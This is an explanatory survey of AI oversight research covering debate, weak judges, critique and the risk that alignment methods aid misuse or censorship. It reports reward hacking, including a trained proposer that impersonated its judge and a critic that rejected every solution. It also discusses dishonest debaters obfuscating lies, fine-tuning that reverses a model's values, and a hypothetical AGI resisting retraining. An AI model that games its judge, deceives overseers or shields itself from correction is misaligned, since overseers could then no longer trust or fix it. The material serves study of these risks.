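Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their example is counting prime numbers, but counting letters works the same way. Suppose the housing office has 1,024 old letters, and 612 of them give the deadline in the first line. One debater, Alice, claims that 640 do. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split that total between the first 512 letters and the last 512. At least one of her two figures must be false, so Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single letter, which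 the judge can read. The judge has checked ten additions and one letter instead of 1,024 letters. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can verify a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges aren't algorithms.

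"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer, accuracy was 74.4%.

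Truth has the advantage in a debate only under several conditions. The debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The judge must be able to check the point that decides the argument, and the evidence must be available. For example, a debate can't establish how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The judge must also follow suitable instructions, such as to reward the most useful true statement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from 2018, raised the question of whether truth would still have the advantage when claims are hard to fact-check.

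A dishonest debater can hide a lie, even a checkable one, in a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest debater can't give a short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that a modified form of debate can reduce the problem. In this form, an honest prover can win if it can break the question into solvable parts and the breakdown is stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts don't overturn the conclusion. If every workable breakdown is unstable, the procedure rejects the argument even when its conclusion is true.

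### The 2024 study of weak model judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of these ideas with language models, though its results are now dated. It used 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0.

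| Type of question | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, where only the debaters see the article | Debate more accurate | Debate more accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with no hidden article | Debate more accurate | A small gain for GPT-3.5, no clear gain for Gemini Pro 1.0, and a loss for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
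| Questions with images | Debate more accurate | No significant difference |

Consultancy was an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On the reading tasks, judges also did better when they read the article themselves than when they relied on debaters to quote from it. Debate therefore helped judges who lacked information much more than judges who lacked skill.

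The researchers then studied cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without an article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer would also be right 84% of the time, but training would then reward the 16% that were wrong. Consultancy came close to this, because judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

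All the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. But developers had trained these models partly to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues warn that this may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) later supported this concern by finding that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, on subjective questions with no correct answer. Some of the apparent advantage of arguing for the truth may therefore come from arguing for what the debater already believes.

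### When debate helps a judge

Newer experiments show more clearly which judges benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with checkable answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

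Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat these two conditions as a hypothesis.

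Debate may help people more consistently than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

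The human result is encouraging, but people were still wrong about 40% of the time after the debate, compared with 50% for random guessing. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among AI judges was riskier. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

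Rhetoric can help either side of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Both debaters worked from the same facts, but the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common biases in judgement. This moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric that wasn't selected this way might have a smaller effect.

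Without an opponent, the truth may have little advantage. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a single AI adviser, which is close to consultancy. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed consistently correct advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Arguing for a true answer helped only when people were already confident in their own answer. A weak supervisor usually works without such feedback, since she would hardly need the adviser if she had the answers.

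### Training against a weak judge

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a single debate, because the model learns to exploit them. Its reward then goes up while its work gets worse, which is called *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on another model's verdicts. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model played both the proposer, which wrote the solution, and a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

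Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge and to sound authoritative, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a supervisor without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

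The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. Even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to find fault with everything because it was rewarded for rejections. In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode that instruction too because correct solutions received higher rewards.

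*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests different kinds of overseer flaw separately. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a word game in which a player gives a clue that should lead a partner to the good words and away from the bad ones. They wrote overseers with known faults: a lazy one ignored some of the good words, a negligent one ignored some of the bad words, and a biased one treated some of the bad words as less of a problem than they were. In the hardest version, they also gave the model extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless one would.

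In consultancy, the model listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, so the overseer only had to check those. In critique, a second model named bad words that the clue might lead to. The table shows how often the overseer's verdict was right in the hardest version, with the model's true score in brackets. With a flawless overseer and no help, the true score was 3.29.

| Overseer's flaw | No assistance | Consultancy | Critique |
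|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 66% (2.71) | 100% (3.11) | 91% (2.87) |
| Negligent | 25% (1.73) | 67% (2.35) | 91% (2.87) |
| Biased | 22% (1.46) | 65% (2.38) | 65% (2.40) |

Consultancy fully made up for laziness, and critique made up for both laziness and negligence. Neither removed the effect of bias, because the overseer still made the final comparison and misjudged how much the bad words mattered. An assistant can show the fourth paragraph to a clerk who stopped reading after the third, but that doesn't help if she thinks the position of the deadline is unimportant.

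### A critic who can't solve the problem

In these experiments, the critic was usually as strong as the proposer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) made the weaker model the critic in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A critic has an easier task than the labeller in weak-to-strong training because it only needs to suggest a useful direction for revision, such as checking a missing condition, and the strong model works out the rest.

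The strong model answered, the weak model commented, and the strong model revised its answer. The weak model solved only 40% of the competition mathematics problems itself, yet its comments raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75%. With a different pair of models, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52% on hard science questions.

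Some of this improvement may come from giving the strong model a second attempt. The researchers didn't test whether it improved when it revised its answer without comments. On the instruction test, the model scored 68.3% even when the researchers reused comments that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, well above the original 61.6%. On the science questions, misleading comments did cancel the benefit. With 16 attempts per question, the strong model found a right answer 83.8% of the time alone, 90.4% with ordinary comments and 83.3% with misleading ones.

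Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a good comment. This raised its average score from 61.6% to 68.7% on the instruction test and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions. However, they counted comments as good only if they led to a correct revision, so the training relied on an answer key or an automatic check as well as weak supervision.

Comments on style can be very simple. The clerk might write "the deadline is hard to find", and the agent might write "the deadline is too easy to find". Both can recognise the result they want without knowing how to rewrite the letter.

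### Whether favouring truth favours good aims

Suppose the housing office uses a debate to choose between a plain draft and a long-winded one, and the agent finds a way to supply the arguments for the long-winded draft. If he falsely claims that it gives the deadline in the first line, he is at a disadvantage because his opponent can quote that line and the judge can check it. But if he claims that tenants take long letters more seriously, the judge can't verify that by reading the drafts, so his rhetoric may have more influence. He could also tell the truth selectively, for instance by praising the long draft for explaining the background more fully.

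Even the first disadvantage disappears when the adversary runs the debate himself. He can ask two models which draft more tenants will misread so that he can send it, and the clerk might ask the same question so that she can avoid it. The correct answer is the same for both, so anything that makes the honest debater more likely to win helps them equally. They also need the same access and pay the same amount, which is small if one critique provides most of the benefit.

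The word-game experiments support the same conclusion. The experimenters decide what counts as correct, as they do in weak-to-strong training, and by the clerk's standards the agent is a biased overseer who gives the wrong weight to a buried deadline. Consultancy and critique would help him notice what he had missed in a draft, but would not change his preference. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training overrode the instruction to give wrong answers because the judge rewarded correct mathematics, not because the instruction was bad. Training with a judge who rewarded buried deadlines would presumably override an instruction to write plainly.

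When debate favors the truth, it does hinder a harmful aim that depends on someone believing something false. A tenant who receives the agent's letter could ask two models to debate what it requires of her, and one could win by quoting the deadline from the fourth paragraph. Before releasing a letter to the agent, the company that provides the model could hold a debate on whether it would mislead readers. In both cases someone other than the agent chooses the question, and the agent can leave that question out of any debate he runs himself.

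We also don't know how well judges would answer this question. Researchers need known answers to measure accuracy, so they have mostly tested debate on questions of fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers a politically divisive subject, COVID-19, but uses claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on value judgements than on their mathematics problems, because judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

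## Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

Steering methods and debates mostly serve whatever aim the user has. One remedy is to train good aims into the model, so that it helps the clerk and refuses the letting agent. Three pairs of researchers have warned, for different reasons, that progress in this direction could also help the wrong people.

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, worry about adversaries who reverse a model's values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about adversaries who rely on a model's obedience. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, worry about governments and companies that choose the model's values. Evidence for one of these arguments is often irrelevant to the others, and the arguments conflict in places.

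The word "alignment" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three. *Task reliability* means that a model does what its developers or users want. *Social judiciousness* means that its use doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends. *Takeover avoidance* means that it doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take control from people. A gain in task reliability would help the agent get his misleading letters, but a model that wrote them more readily would be less aligned by the standard of social judiciousness.

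### Whether a sharper sense of good and bad is easier to reverse

West and Aydin reason roughly as follows:

1. A model can avoid bad behaviour only if it can tell it from good behaviour.
2. Alignment training sharpens this distinction inside the model and separates it from everything else the model represents, such as subject matter and grammar.
3. Once the distinction stands apart, someone can reverse the model's behaviour along it and leave its other abilities intact.
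4. So a better-aligned model may be easier to turn towards opposing values.

They usually hedge the conclusion with "may", but state it as fact in places, including a figure caption. They also call for formal and systematic study. They expect the problem to arise with activations and prompts, and also with finished answers, which a second model can rewrite. The agent could ask the first model for a plain letter and have his own small model pad it out. No training of the first model can prevent that, because the second model does the rewriting.

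Chatbot users had described something similar in 2023. They called it the Waluigi effect, after the mischievous double of a video-game character, and suggested that training a model to be helpful, for example, can make hostility easier to bring out. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical mechanism that shows how the effect could arise, but not how common it is.

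In a toy example, a program scores the activations behind each letter. Plain letters mostly score above zero and long-winded ones mostly below, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. An agent then subtracts the difference between the two group averages from the score of every plain letter.

| | Average plain score | Average long-winded score | Scatter (standard deviation) | Size of push | Plain letters that cross zero |
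|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for plainness | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Training moves the piles apart | +3 | −3 | 1 | 6 | 99.9% |
| Training tightens the piles | +1 | −1 | 1/3 | 2 | 99.9% |

Either kind of training makes reversal more reliable, as the paradox predicts. But if the piles have moved apart, the agent needs a push three times as large. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, damage to unrelated answers grows with the square of the push, so he would do about nine times as much damage. Only tighter piles give him a more reliable reversal without more damage. The clerk benefits in the same way if she has to turn a long-winded model back into a plain one.

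Real models meet the first premise. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions about AI behaviour. The model chose misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. It could therefore identify the bad answers. But identifying a misaligned AI's answers on request isn't the same as behaving like a misaligned AI, and the test didn't include a less aligned version of the same model for comparison.

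It is less clear that alignment training creates the separation. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied political censorship in Chinese-origin models, using nine open-weight models from five labs. Frank distinguishes detecting a sensitive subject from "routing", which is how the model then responds, and concludes that alignment often changes the routing. If so, training could greatly change a model's behaviour without making the underlying distinction any sharper. Frank also found that classifiers trained on the models' activations could reach 100% accuracy even on control data with shuffled labels, so a perfect separation between two groups can be an artefact of the measurement.

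Real traits are also related in more complicated ways than the single good-bad dichotomy the paradox assumes. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how training a model on one trait changes its others. If all the traits lay along a single line, the effect of trait A on trait B should predict the effect of B on A. It did so fairly well with reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56) but poorly with supervised fine-tuning (0.18). Much of the change after fine-tuning didn't depend on which trait the researchers chose.

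Nobody seems to have tested the paradox directly by measuring, at several points in one model's alignment training, how sharply the model separates good from bad and how easily its alignment can be reversed. The nearest evidence is the film-review experiment by Ji and colleagues, in which models with more positive training lost their positivity faster. They attribute this to a tendency to revert towards pretrained behaviour, which doesn't require a sharper separation of good from bad. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that well-separated traits are easier to steer, but they compared different traits and models. The paradox is therefore plausible when someone can edit activations, but it hasn't been shown to hold for alignment in general.

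### Building values in from the start

If reversal is easy because values are separate from skills, developers could try to keep the two together. West and Aydin themselves proposed this a year later in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), which suggests rewriting training text so that the model absorbs values along with knowledge from the first token. The text would describe a single narrator's experiences, arranged from simple to complex. A guide to business letters might become a story in which a kind colleague shows the narrator why tenants need to see the deadline first.

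The proposal would require developers to commit to a set of values before training begins and to use existing models to rewrite an enormous amount of text. The finished model might also adapt poorly to new roles. Aydin and colleagues offer no experiments and accept that early alignment alone may not be enough.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a milder version, in which a model trains on many documents about the desired values after its main pretraining but before it learns to follow instructions. Their models chose ships for fictional trading runs. One model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another trained on the same number about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives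 conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the last stage of training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, favouring the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The fairer motive was more fragile here, which would be a problem for supervisors if it held generally. But this may be because the charter has seven clauses to apply, while seeking profit only requires finding the cheapest crew. In a variant with reinforcement learning, even a model that had read about neither motive came to prefer profit.

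In conversation, the altered charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as the unaltered one, so a clerk who asked about its values would not have noticed the change. The experiment doesn't rule out Aydin and colleagues' proposal, which would introduce values much earlier, but it gives little reason to expect that a large volume of early text alone will protect a model from someone who can fine-tune it.

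### Why obedience can serve the wrong person

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment could make misuse easier even if nobody reverses the model. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, but they think the same tradeoff might exist for current systems, with lower stakes.

A misaligned AGI might try to take control from humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Alignment reduces that risk by making the system pursue goals people have chosen. But a group that controlled an aligned AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. The group would need the AGI to be aligned, because it couldn't carry out a long plan with a system that didn't follow its instructions.

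*Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (Friederich, 2023) defines a completely aligned AGI as one that does whatever its operators want. Friederich argues that, because such an AGI could dangerously concentrate power, democracies might do better to develop an unaligned, "symbiotic" AGI, governed somewhat as societies govern academia or a constitutional court.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the definition leaves open whose goals the system follows, a group they call the *alignment target*. If the target is the housing office alone, the office can use the model against its tenants. Alignment doesn't imply misuse if the target includes the tenants and everyone else whose interests matter morally. But anyone with enough access can use the same training techniques to give the model a new target. They therefore regard the tradeoff as an empirical matter and think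 it likely that some influential alignment techniques raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this conclusion speculative.

They also distinguish *static* from *dynamic alignment*. A statically aligned system's goals match the target's current goals, regardless of what the target later wants, while a dynamically aligned system's goals continue to match as the target's goals change.

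Suppose the office has trained a model to put the deadline first in every letter. A new law then requires letters to open with the tenant's rights. Months later, the agent gets into the office's account and asks the model to put the deadline in the fourth paragraph.

| Event | Statically aligned model | Dynamically aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| The law changes | Still puts the deadline first, against the office's new wishes | Opens with the tenant's rights, as the office now wants |
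| The agent uses the office's account | Still puts the deadline first | Moves the deadline, because the request seems to come from the office |

A dynamically aligned model can adapt to the law, but the agent can also redirect it. Static alignment protects the office from him, but the model gradually stops doing what the office needs. For a very capable system, this drift could bring back the risk of takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current techniques produce. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed set of preferences looks static.

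The same difficulty affects *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction or shutdown by authorised people. A model that accepted only the corrections it judged good would be relying on its own judgement, which might be what people need to correct. It therefore has to accept some changes because of who makes them, so it will also accept bad changes from the same people.

Corrigibility researchers acknowledge this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could update a correctable system to serve private interests, and calls for limits on who may update it, how, and through which channels. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which proposes making corrigibility a model's central aim, says this needs careful governance to prevent misuse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one,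 which follows any instruction. According to that paper, no one has solved the problem of making a system corrigible while keeping ethical limits on misuse. A corrigible model could turn away the agent if it could tell that he didn't speak for the office, but it would still obey a dishonest director who did.

### Aims that a model refuses from everyone

A model can be more flexible about some things than others. The office could let its staff choose the length and tone of letters but train the model never to obscure a deadline, whoever asks. Making the model more obedient about tone would then not help the agent achieve his aim.

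Developers already write rules of this kind. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which assigns different degrees of trust to the company, the businesses that build on the model and ordinary users. But the guidance also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people, explicitly including Anthropic and its employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) go further in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. They argue that such limits should be a goal of their own because alignment often depends on context and preference, whereas hard limits should hold even when someone is actively trying to get round them.

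So better alignment doesn't necessarily make misuse easier when the model refuses an aim from everyone, as long as it recognises the aim and nobody retrains it. The model won't recognise the aim if the agent asks only for a long, formal letter with the background first. It may also miss the aim in situations that training didn't cover. When Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the seven charter rules in the final training, their larger model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about all seven, and 19% of the time if it hadn't.

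The risk of misuse through retraining depends on who has access to the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that current models refuse some requests even from their designers, but the designers can still change the models. They consider this safeguard unstable because it depends on the designers' good will or on someone tightly controlling the designers.

An AGI that is capable enough and has a goal of resisting misuse might protect itself from retraining. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it would largely succeed, though it could still have specific weaknesses. But customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and safety researchers want one that accepts correction. A system that can stop a malicious designer from changing its goals may be able to stop an honest designer from fixing a mistake in them just as well.

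### When the adversary runs the model

A censor inside a government or an AI company can decide what the model is supposed to refuse, so the model's safeguards aren't an obstacle. Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making models follow human values will also serve censors, and their paper won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

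All alignment suppresses or changes some output, so misuse needs a definition that doesn't cover every refusal. Under the paper's definition, an application is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have no insight into the decision and cannot contest it. The paper then collects cases from each stage at which developers can shape a model.

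| Stage | Reported case |
|---|---|
| Training text | Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter out politically problematic text, and the Communist Party's newspaper has worked on a "mainstream values corpus" for training |
| Training after pretraining | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party |
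| Standing instructions | Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that Musk disagreed with, and its political tone soon shifted |
| Checks on finished answers | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of President Xi with a refusal after writing it |

They also cite reports of state intervention in countries including Vietnam, Russia and Iran, and pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to remove instructions about diversity. One government's rules can affect users in other countries, because a company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to apply that market's rules to everyone than to maintain separate versions.

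These cases show that developers and states already use alignment methods to control information. The evidence for this is firmer than the evidence for the paradox or the AGI tradeoff, but it doesn't show that *better* methods have led to more censorship. Keyword lists are old technology, and Ball and Hackemann point out that a government can simply ban a model. The Grok case does suggest how better methods could help a censor. Some of the crude changes to Grok's instructions also produced antisemitic answers, which more precise control would have avoided.

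Frank's study gives another reason to expect subtler censorship. In one family of models, outright refusals on political subjects fell to zero while answers that steered the account of events rose to the maximum. Counting only refusals would have suggested that censorship had disappeared.

The censorship argument is in tension with the alignment paradox. A censored model is well aligned with the censor, so if good alignment is easy to reverse, censorship should be too. Frank recovered accurate answers from most of the models, although one began to invent facts because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. People who can download a model may therefore be able to undo a censor's work, much as an adversary can undo a responsible developer's, but people who can only chat with it can't, which leaves the advantage with whoever runs the service.

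Most of Ball and Hackemann's censors are powerful, but an insider can be weak. If the agent took a job at the company that provides the model, he might gain access to its weights, usually the supervisor's advantage, without having any more money or staff than before. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put someone who steals the weights in the same position as a designer, and recommend that safety evaluations cover misuse by both as well as by ordinary users.

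### Reducing one risk without raising the other

Few publications answer these three papers directly. The most relevant criticism concerns an earlier version of the tradeoff by Inchul Yum, who argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to do more harm than good because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a tradeoff but rejects that conclusion. Yum's list of harms includes surveillance, for example, which depends on advances in computer vision and language models that will probably happen whether or not anyone solves alignment. Only the difference that alignment makes should count:

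`net change in expected harm = added misuse risk × harm of misuse − removed takeover risk × harm of takeover`

Suppose, for illustration, that a misuse catastrophe and an AI takeover would be equally bad. If alignment raised the chance of misuse from 3% to 4% and cut the chance of takeover from 5% to 2%, it would still be worthwhile. If it raised the chance of misuse by three percentage points and cut the chance of takeover by only one, it wouldn't be. Kirk-Giannini objects that Yum leaves takeover out of the list of possible harms, and that comic failures of translation software are no guide to what a capable, misaligned agent might do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always raises misuse risk. Nobody has reliable values for the terms in the formula, so we can use it to locate the disagreement but not to resolve it.

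The tradeoff may also be avoidable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see promise in robustness research, which is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It doesn't give anyone finer control over what the model does, so it leads less directly to misuse. They suggest a wider programme of "worst-case AI safety" to find ways to prevent takeover without developing techniques for detailed control of behaviour.

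However, robustness also preserves bad behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be impossible to redirect, and a censor would welcome a model that citizens couldn't persuade. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence of this from models that researchers had deliberately given faults. Training them to respond more consistently suppressed reward hacking but amplified sycophancy. The clerk should therefore check what her model does before she makes it harder to change.

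Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think governance looks more promising than technical work alone, because many policies could be "uniform improvements" that reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. Slowing a race between developers would leave more time for every kind of safety work, and independent risk assessments before release could check for both dangers. Clear liability for harm would give companies a reason to prevent both. Jha and colleagues agree that outside evaluations and filtering training data can help with alignment in several senses of the word. They warn that evaluators must still test for the right thing, since an audit for demographic bias won't show whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

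Some policies do involve a tradeoff. More public funding for current alignment techniques would bring both their benefits and their misuse risks. Publishing a powerful model's weights lets more people misuse it, but it also lets independent researchers study its safety and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't give a general answer on whether weights should be published. They expect social measures to work better against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on people's motives, access and resources.

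Governance can't be relied on when the government itself misuses the model. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their training methods and data at least to independent auditors, but they recognise that a hostile state or an uncooperative company could refuse. Even in the United States, they note, free-speech law might partly protect a private company that manipulates its model's answers. They therefore ask for standard tests of censorship and political bias that outsiders can run through an ordinary chat interface, and for enough competition that users who find a problem can switch to another model. They don't want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards would also help criminals.

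## Checking who the user is before granting access

A closed model can't reliably distinguish the clerk from the letting agent by their words, but the company that runs it can check who holds each account, because every request passes through its servers. The company can then give some users more access than others, so two people who type the same words may get different responses.

### What a provider can hold back

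The simplest restriction is to return only text, which prevents both the clerk and the agent from using proxy tuning. This restriction favours the clerk only if the provider exempts her from it.

A provider that keeps the weights also runs any fine-tuning, so it can read a customer's examples beforehand and test the resulting model afterwards. These checks could catch openly harmful examples but probably not the agent's, since a hundred letters with the deadline in the fourth paragraph look like ordinary bad writing. The provider can also decline to offer fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't support it on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to its developer page *Daybreak Red*.

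A *blocking classifier* is a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose a letter-writing service scores each request for the risk that the letter will mislead its reader, and blocks anything above 0.3. A request for a long, formal letter that opens with the background scores 0.5, whoever sends it. The service therefore blocks an honest solicitor along with the agent, and raising the threshold to 0.8 would let both through.

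*Tiered access* means giving users different capabilities or safeguards based on their verified identity and purpose. The service could keep its classifier's threshold at 0.3 for the public and set it at 0.8 for accounts it has checked. The classifier would be no more accurate, but the service would be using information that isn't in the request.

How much this helps depends on how often the check makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people want such letters and 50 of them mean to mislead someone. If the check passes 90% of honest applicants and 10% of dishonest ones, it admits 855 honest people and 5 dishonest ones. The dishonest share falls from 5% of applicants to about 0.6% of those admitted. But the check also turns away 95 honest people, nearly twice the number of dishonest applicants.

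OpenAI and Anthropic both run tiered access for cybersecurity. The need is clear in this field because searching for a flaw in a program is much the same whether someone intends to repair it or use it to break in.

### OpenAI's tiers

Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's scheme for vetted security workers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it worked in May. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders had the same model with classifiers that blocked less, for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. They still couldn't use it to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. A smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less, without aiming to make it much more capable.

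In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users the general model with looser safeguards, and Red gives them specialised models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced security requests, most of which an ordinary user would expect a model to refuse.

| Access | What differs from standard access | Requests answered |
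|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | No system-level screening of security requests | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | An earlier model trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | A newer model trained to refuse less and to do some specialised tasks better | 95.0% |

Removing the outer screening raised the rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused almost everything on the list. The big increase came from using a model with different weights. A tier can therefore be a setting on the same model or a different model, and only a different model made much difference on these requests. OpenAI chose requests more advanced than the everyday defensive work it recommends Daybreak Blue for, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with that work.

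The figures also measure willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working demonstrations, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports.

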